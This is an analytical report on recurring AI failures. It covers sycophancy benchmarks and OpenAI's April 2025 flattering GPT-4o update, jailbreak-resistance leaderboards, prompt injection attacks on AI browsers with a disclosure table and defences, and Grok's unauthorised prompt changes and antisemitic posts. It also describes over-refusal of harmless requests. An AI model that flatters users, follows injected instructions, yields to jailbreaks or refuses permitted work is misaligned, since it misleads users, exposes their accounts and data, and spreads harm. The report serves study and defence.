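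Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

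The third experiment is the most relevant to sanctions. Participants received money for correct answers and were told after each question whether they had been right. Both measures reduced deference to the faulty chatbot, but neither eliminated it. Lawyers usually get much weaker feedback, because a false citation may go unnoticed and a penalty may come months later. But a lawyer risks a career rather than a small reward, and can look up a case more easily than most people can check a puzzle. The experiments help explain careless reliance on AI, but they can't be used to predict how often lawyers will be careless.

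Correcting a particular falsehood may work better than a general warning. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article they then read. Debunking the article reduced its influence, and only the warning and debunking together eliminated it. The equivalent for a lawyer would be a program that marks the specific citation it cannot find, so the lawyer knows which one to check.

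### Is it a small problem?

Charlotin has collected more than 2,300 cases but does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered." Charlotin considers hallucination mostly a technical problem that engineers can partly fix. This modest assessment is more credible because Charlotin also develops a reference-checking program with paid plans, and so has a commercial reason to call the problem large.

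According to Liu and colleagues, many judges repeatedly describe invented citations as an "enormous waste of judicial resources." When a filer does not check citations, the opponent's lawyers, the judge's clerks and the judge have to check them, and proving that a case does not exist can take longer than finding one that does. Lee had expected the technology to solve the problem by now, but still considers the problem significant in Britain and abroad.

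Both sides could be right about the facts, since Charlotin is judging how common the cases are and the judges are describing the harm each one does. They differ more over who should fix the problem. If Charlotin is right that better models caused the decline, then the decline is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful, just as the surge of 2025 was weak evidence that the models had become worse. A lawyer who never checks citations will get into less trouble with a better model without having learned anything. The judges' complaint would still stand, because lawyers could have prevented nearly all of these errors in 2023 by looking up the cases.

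Better records would help settle how common the problem is. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes two proposals. One would make courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would reduce the delay and gaps in Charlotin's searches but still miss fakes that nobody noticed. The other would make filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. That might stop a careless lawyer, who would have to find the case, but the lawyers in *Mata* gave the court copies that ChatGPT had written.

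An audit of randomly chosen filings, like the one of scientific references, would measure the failure rate directly. It would need a baseline from before ChatGPT, because people also make citation errors without AI. Liu and colleagues' checker found more than ten such errors in briefs filed before 2022.

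## Have sycophancy and jailbreaks come back in newer models?

Court records include only the invented citations that somebody noticed. Researchers can measure sycophancy and jailbreaks more directly by giving each new model the same prompts and scoring every answer. The sycophancy results seem to conflict, because developers report large reductions in their own models while outside researchers find little lasting improvement.

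### The flattering update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then answered most ChatGPT users, and the new version began to flatter people. Willison cites a Reddit post by a user who had proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and encouraged the user to invest $30,000 in it. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

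OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could act much faster than Waymo because it had an older version ready to restore.

The problem came from reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer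 an agreeable answer, so rewarding their approval probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI's shorter, earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company followed the users' reactions rather than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

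OpenAI therefore knew of the danger and could have prevented this surge by testing for it. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to announce even subtle updates. Willison compared the longer statement to a good report on a service outage. These promises can also be used to judge the company later, because a second surge of the same kind would mean that OpenAI had not kept them or that they were not enough.

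### What developers report

OpenAI says it significantly reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early data from real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn, so the improvement was more than a recovery from the April surge.

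Some users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal. OpenAI made it warmer, with touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's user forum, a user quotes the notice and complains that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it hadn't before. OpenAI and the user could both be right, because a test of whether a model endorses bad ideas may not count stock praise.

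For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers used software to find about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Another program judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answer, compared with 9% otherwise.

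Anthropic then wrote practice scenarios based on the ways people push back in conversations about relationships, and used them to train its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. The test gave each model the start of a real conversation in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, and presented the earlier Claude's replies as the model's own. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so this makes it harder for them to stop being sycophantic.

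The test is hard, but the comparison may still favour the newer model because Anthropic chose conversations in which older versions had failed. A new model that failed just as often overall, but in different conversations, would look better on this set. Anthropic also says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models.

### What outsiders find

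In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight of Google's Gemini models from three generations on 350 prompts designed to draw out sycophancy, for example by demanding praise or building on a false premise. Each model answered the prompts under three conditions: with no added instruction, with a simple instruction to challenge false premises, and with a long list of reasoning steps. An AI judge scored the 8,830 answers from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

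| Gemini generation | All models, all conditions | All models, no added instruction | Flash model only, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 | 1.71 |
| 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 1.53 |

Sycophancy rose in the second generation and fell in the third, which did not differ significantly from the first. The averages cover different mixes of models. Gemini 2.0 had no large "Pro" version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most sycophantic model in the study. But the mix does not explain the pattern, because Flash, a smaller model in all three generations, showed the same rise and fall.

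Keough worked alone, and the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models tested and received the lowest score. This conflict of interest matters less than it might seem, because a judge from another company, DeepSeek, gave all three generations scores about half a point lower than Gemini's when it scored them in the same batch, and a uniform bias cannot create a rise and fall. The size of the scores is more doubtful, because Gemini's scores correlated only weakly (0.23) with those of five human raters, who included Keough and three family members.

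In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, a person described a decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. The researchers then counted the considerations for and against that leaning in each reply.

All 54 models offered more support than opposition. The earliest were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and that rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as a version the researchers told to make users feel confident in their choice.

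### How all of these results can be true

The choice of starting point explains part of the difference. With no added instruction, Gemini's average fell from 2.64 to 2.01 between the second and third generations. Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, that is a 38% drop. Google could truthfully have announced a large improvement, even though the third generation was no better than the first. Developers usually compare a new model with the one before it, and they can publish only the comparisons that went well.

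The tests also measure different points in a conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann scored a model's first reply, before any pushback. Anthropic trained Claude to cope with pushback and tested it in the middle of conversations that had already gone wrong. A model could become much better at holding its position without giving a more balanced first answer. As with the two benchmarks that ranked Gemini first and last for sycophancy, a single score can't measure all of these behaviours.

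Individual companies can also make progress that doesn't show up in an industry-wide trend. If two developers halve their rates while others get worse, the average may hardly move. The 54 models are enough to rule out a large rise or fall in this measure, but not a modest one.

The evidence supports the claim that some developers have reduced the kinds of sycophancy they targeted, but not that new models are generally less sycophantic than old ones. Gemini 2.5 was clearly more sycophantic than the previous generation.

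### Where sycophancy comes from in training

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, the stage in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update fits this. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the explanation on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It then learns from examples of good answers, a stage called instruction tuning, and after that from preferences.

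The team ran three sycophancy tests on each model, which gave nine comparisons. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

The earlier training stages affected different kinds of sycophancy differently. On SycEval, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the models scored between 59% and 78% after learning only to predict text, and instruction tuning lowered those scores. On ELEPHANT, which measures flattery and validation in personal advice, instruction tuning raised scores from between 41% and 53% to between 75% and 84%. Models may therefore learn to give in to arguments largely from the text they are first trained on, while they seem to learn to flatter and validate users from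 the example answers used in instruction tuning.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' taste for agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also found little sign that users want more flattery. Participants in their experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. But the three models have at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and unlike GPT-4o, none of them learned from the live reactions of millions of users.

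The two accounts are compatible. Early training can set a model's usual level of sycophancy, and a badly chosen reward can still push one version far above it. Returning to the older version of GPT-4o removed the surge in a day, but it could not remove the sycophancy that version already had.

### The cost of reducing it

A simple instruction can greatly reduce sycophancy. In Keough's study, Gemini models had an average sycophancy score of 3.27 on prompts that demanded praise, but only 1.28 when instructed to put truth before agreement. Because the remedy is so simple, continued sycophancy looks like negligence. However, a model that refuses to agree with anyone would also score very well on these prompts.

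*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured this side effect by giving models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that a different answer was right. The claim came either from the user, with no support, or from a source that the prompt described as reliable, such as a textbook. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was correct.

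| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the reliable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |

Opus 5 seems more stubborn than Sonnet 5, rather than better at judging evidence. It would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also ignored the reliable source nearly three times out of four and distinguished less between the two kinds of claim. Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect within a single model. The more they reduced agreement with the user, the more they reduced agreement with the reliable source (a correlation of 0.87 for the most advanced models).

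The researchers also told models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The models followed the user's mistaken claim about as often as before, so winning the user's approval was probably not the main reason. Shapira and colleagues argue that the models give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt. That would explain why Yang's team found the same behavior in models that had only been trained to predict text and had no users to please.

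This trade-off concerns facts and may not apply to flattery, which researchers can adjust separately from agreement. Reducing flattery may cause a different problem. Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A company that leaves some sycophancy in its model may therefore be avoiding a worse fault. To judge whether the company has learned, testers need to measure both how often the model gives in to bad claims and how often it accepts good ones.

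### Are newer models harder to jailbreak?

Jailbreak test results depend partly on the attackers' skill and patience. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

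In some cases, the attacks had become much harder to find. Experts needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. AISI does not name the systems, so the comparison shows what the best defences can achieve rather than whether one developer improved. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas, and progress elsewhere was much slower.

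More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work a company puts into them.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, began publishing *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four leading models. The group made the same 1,500 jailbreak attempts on each model. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and experts guided the other 500. An attempt counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

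| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert-guided attempts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Zero is a strong result, but jailbreaks could still exist. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Franco (2026) included such attacks in sustained automated testing, and the most effective one obtained harmful answers to 6.1% of requests from Claude Fable 5 and 11.5% from the older Claude Opus 4.8. This is consistent with the zero result, because a model can give harmful answers to 6.1% of requests without any single attack working on most requests.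 AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which cites OpenAI's safety document.

FAR.AI also tested some earlier models, which gives a rough view of each company's progress. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other area.

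This is stronger evidence of a failure to learn than most sycophancy results. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and other companies already use defences against it. If so, the developers of the two weaker models could have known of the problem and prevented much of it. They may answer that strict safeguards also block legitimate work, and this does happen. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably than its predecessor when writing code, but also refuses too many harmless ones. Still, a company that accepts weaker safeguards for this reason has made a choice, and can't blame the resulting weaknesses on an unsolved technical problem.

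### What an incident count would miss

Experts jailbroke both of the systems that AISI compared, but one took 40 times as long as the other. A count of successful jailbreaks would score them equally. When a failure is still possible in every model, a count of incidents cannot distinguish a safeguard that delays an attacker for minutes from one that delays them all day.

Sycophancy is hard to track through public reports because it is so common. In one two-month sample, about 3,400 of Anthropic's 38,000 conversations (nine per cent) showed it. Probably almost none of these cases reached a journalist or an incident database, because people who enjoy being told they are right have little reason to complain. Keough's repeated test showed that Gemini became more sycophantic in one generation and recovered in the next, a change that press reports would be unlikely to reveal.

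A test score does not measure harm, however. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people made decisions with or without advice from a chatbot. The chatbot favoured their initial leanings, yet talking to it moved them away from those leanings on average, apparently because it also gave them useful information. More than 80% of surveyed experts had predicted the opposite. By contrast, Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths that people have linked to sycophantic chatbots. An average over thousands of ordinary prompts would barely reflect such rare cases, which incident records can capture better.

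Repeated tests also cover only the failures that somebody thought to test for. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's tests in April 2025 because none of them measured sycophancy, and the problem became obvious within days of public release.

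## Why does prompt injection reappear in each new AI agent and browser?

In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, someone other than the user puts instructions where the user's AI agent will read them. The agent may follow them while logged in to the user's accounts. Since the summer of 2025, researchers have demonstrated this in one AI browser after another.

### One stream of text

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. That text includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page that the agent is reading, with no separate channel for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve that CV, the model may follow it.

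Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to prioritize the real instructions. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but the model still has to distinguish instructions from data, and it can make mistakes.

In a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for database commands. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can insert a command of their own. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

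A failure can keep recurring even after a complete fix exists. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. Safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their software. Even if someone invented a complete fix for prompt injection tomorrow, the attacks would probably recur for years.

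### Why browsers are especially exposed

Any product built on a language model inherits the model's vulnerability to prompt injection. Products differ in how much untrusted text the model reads and how much it can do. Anthropic has explained that browser agents are at greater risk on both counts, because any web page or advertisement can carry an attack and the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

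Browser agents can also bypass the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content. Normally, a malicious page cannot see the bank account open in the next tab, but an agent that can read both pages can carry information from one to the other. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They found that in several browsers, the policy protected users only as well as the agent resisted prompt injection.

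Researchers completed a data theft in the agent mode of OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack. The AI features in Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer because they had less access to web pages, but they could do less for the user. That trade-off may not be permanent. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues built a version of the same-origin policy for an open-source AI browser and report that it kept the agent useful and slowed it only a little.

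### The disclosures so far

Brave, which makes a rival browser, published the first disclosures about Comet. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) describes how a malicious web page could have given an attacker access to a user's emails. Brave's Chaikin and Sahib then found more flaws in Comet and in a browser called Fellou, and in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* they called the problem "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers." Atlas launched the same month, and users posted attacks on it within days, according to Fortune (2025).

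Security firms made several of the 2026 disclosures. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports LayerX's findings, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports Manifold Security's. Adversa AI describes its own discovery in *Grok chat history leak* (2026). The latest entry in the table comes from *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026). A dash means these accounts include no response from the maker.

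| Date | Product | Finder | What an attacker could do | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside researchers | Obtain data without a click from the user | – |
| August 2025 | Comet | Brave | Get into a user's emails | – |
| October 2025 | Comet, Fellou | Brave | Misuse the agent's browser tools | – |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | Users and researchers | Manipulate the agent's behaviour | OpenAI pointed to its existing protections |
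| December 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | Send emails in the user's name | Updated the model and safeguards |
| Early 2026 | Seven browsers | University of Washington | Steal data from another site (completed on Atlas only) | Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged; OpenAI declined the report; Anthropic did not reply |
| June 2026 | Atlas, Comet, Claude's extension, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | LayerX | Steal login credentials | OpenAI fixed it; Anthropic's patch failed, according to LayerX; Perplexity closed the report without acting; the other three did not reply |
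| July 2026 | Claude for Chrome | Manifold Security | Read email, documents and calendar | – |
| August 2026 | Grok | Adversa AI | Obtain full chat histories without a click | – |
| September 2026 | AI features in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome | Outside researchers | Take control of the AI features, and in some cases reach files | – |

Accounts of the Washington study differ on who besides OpenAI turned it down. The project page names Firefox, while the University of Washington's announcement names Perplexity. OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had no complete prompt injection attack, but they describe their attack on Atlas as a full proof of concept.

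The July and September attacks required a malicious extension in the user's browser. In the July case, Claude's extension did not check whether a click came from the user. This is an ordinary, fixable programming fault, so it is a different type of failure when incidents are grouped by cause, even though the harm is much the same.

The table, like other records of security flaws, has no denominator, so it cannot show whether AI browsers are becoming safer. Most of the finders sell security products or, in Brave's case, a competing browser, which gives them a reason to publicise what they find.

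### What the makers knew and what they shipped

The makers knew about the problem. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) explained the risk before any of the browser disclosures. When OpenAI launched Atlas, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, published a statement about prompt injection. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Willison took this as evidence that the company was "keenly aware of the problems", but he remained sceptical of browser agents in general.

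Atlas shipped with a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode that keeps the user involved on sensitive sites. OpenAI also adopted several of Brave's recommendations, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page by one of Brave's researchers. Logged-out mode should be effective at limiting damage, because an agent with no access to an inbox cannot leak the emails in it, but it also prevents the agent from answering the user's email.

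OpenAI then trained a language model to attack Atlas. The model writes an injection, tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would react, and refines it over several rounds. In one test, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the attack made it send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant agent, which all Atlas users had by December 22, 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." It contains no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), doubts that this kind of testing changes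 the underlying problem.

Google takes a similar view. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on." For Chrome, Google has described limits on which sites an agent may interact with and a checker that can reject the agent's next action.

Much less is known about Comet, Perplexity's browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no safety tests of Comet as an agent and no testing by third parties. Perplexity had published research on prompt injection, but no results for Comet.

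Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It first released its browser agent as a limited pilot in August 2025, along with test results, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. When Anthropic published *Claude in Chrome is generally available* a year later, its newest models resisted every attack in the original test. Anthropic retired that test and wrote a harder one.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Successful attacks |
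|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Claude, no added safeguards | 23.6% |
| Pilot, 2025 | Claude, safeguards at launch | 11.2% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5, no added safeguards | 17.6% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5, current safeguards | 0% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Fable 5, current safeguards | 0.3% |

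This is real progress, and much of it seems to come from the newer models themselves. The safeguards of November 2025 barely helped Opus 4.5 against the stronger attacks. The current ones include a program that checks each action against the user's request before the agent carries it out. But the figures only cover attacks Anthropic's testers thought of, and they do not show whether the attack LayerX reported in June would still work. Even a 0.3% success rate means three successes in a thousand attempts, and an attacker can easily post the same text on a thousand web pages.

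Old tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that none of a set of existing test attacks succeeded against a recent model, but 17.5% of the new attacks written for the study did.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

David C's most important advice is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and to use ordinary software to restrict what it can do. One rule is that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. An agent that opens emails from anyone then could not forward the user's private files, however persuasive the email.

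Researchers have built several systems on this principle. In CaMeL, from Google and ETH Zurich, the model writes a program to carry out the user's request. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. Progent checks each action against permissions the model has written. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) makes the model commit to any action that changes something, such as a payment, before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code, rather than rules written by the model, then blocks the action unless the user's request states the recipient, amount or destination.

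They compared the systems on 15 openly available models, most of them small, in almost 14,000 simulated attacks per system:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The two safest systems completed little more than half as many tasks as an undefended agent. The loss might be smaller with the large models in commercial browsers, because small models often wrote CaMeL programs that did not run. CapLite's guarantee covers whom an agent pays or writes to, but an attacker could still influence the wording of a message or the answer the user reads.

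Other tests found similar reductions, but the defences disrupted the agents' work to very different degrees. *Kairos* (2026) reports a system that cut the share of successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. The defended agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as the undefended one (51.7% versus 53.3%), but far fewer during an attack (37.1% versus 55.5%). In *LivePI* (2026), a set of rules stopped every attack and sent fewer than 1% of actions for review. However, the researchers wrote seven of those rules for the risks in their own test, so the rules may work less well in a product that meets unfamiliar risks.

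Attackers also adapt to defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack designed to beat a defence called Progent. The attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, whereas tailored attacks on defences that rely on the model's own judgment have raised success rates from near zero to over 90%. The researchers warn that their attack may simply have been weak. Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to the model, and it cut task completion in a workplace chat application from 47.5% to 20.8%.

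Some attacks work without making the agent do anything forbidden. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker can corrupt an agent's reasoning so that it makes a bad choice that looks valid. If a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle and a hidden instruction changes how the agent judges the reviews, a rule that allows it to buy kettles won't prevent the bad purchase.

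Models therefore remain vulnerable to prompt injection, but makers can already prevent much of the harm if they accept a less capable or more expensive product. This matters in judging whether makers who launch with the flaw have failed to learn.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nearly every entry in the disclosure table is a researcher's demonstration, with no known victim. In December 2025, the OECD's incident monitor classed the risk to Atlas as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported a specific harm (*OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*, 2025).

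Real prompt injections exist on the web, but most are crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Website operators had placed four fifths of these injections on their own sites. In a slightly larger collection, common aims included protecting content from AI systems and detecting bots. Thirteen models shown such pages followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when they could see the page's structure. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed attacks with unusual wording.

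Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests that AI systems stay away. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but without the advanced methods that researchers had published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a low base.

Criminals have since shown more interest. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). The following month, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Neither report establishes how often the attacks succeed. Probably only a small share of successful attacks are detected, because a user whose agent quietly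 forwards an email may never find out. The lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that there are few.

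## Do AI companies repeat their own public chatbot failures?

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X. Two weeks later, Democratic and Republican members of Congress described the posts as part of a pattern in a letter to Musk (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). xAI called the posts an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"*.

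A company cannot easily claim it never heard of its own failures, so this dispute is about the other two premises, that it could have prevented the later failure and that the later failure was of the same type. Repeats within a company follow three patterns. Sometimes the same cause returns, which suggests the remedy was missing or incomplete. Sometimes a different cause leads to a similar harm, which may mean the company fixed one fault without guarding against others like it. And sometimes the company overcorrects, and the remedy for one failure produces the opposite failure.

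### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture had added the line without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). He also said that code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk had no part in it (eWeek). xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, but removing it did not stop anyone from making a similar change.

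On May 14, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that IT-Online reproduced, xAI said the change broke its internal policies. Grok also expressed doubt that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change for that too.

This time somebody had got around the review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It published the prompts within days (The Decoder, 2025). The other two promises are harder for outsiders to verify, and the members of Congress were still asking in July which checks xAI had introduced.

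These two failures have essentially the same cause, which is that one person could alter what Grok told everyone on X. Reviewers missed the first change, and somebody bypassed them for the second. Software that blocked any change until a named senior colleague approved it would probably have stopped both. xAI had nearly three months after the first failure to add such a rule.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

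On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to PolitiFact, xAI changed the published prompt over that weekend to tell Grok to assume that the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Another update went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and, according to the congressional letter, repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. on July 8.

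xAI traced the failure to code that had added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. Its engineers experimented with the instructions to see which ones mattered, and found three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok joined in with whatever hatred was already in a thread.

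xAI said that the language model underneath was not at fault. Musk gave a somewhat different picture. On July 9 he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. Three days later he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post quoted by Maginative. The accounts are compatible, because a bad instruction can bring out something a model learned in training. But if Musk was right about the model, deleting the instructions removed the trigger and left the tendency in place.

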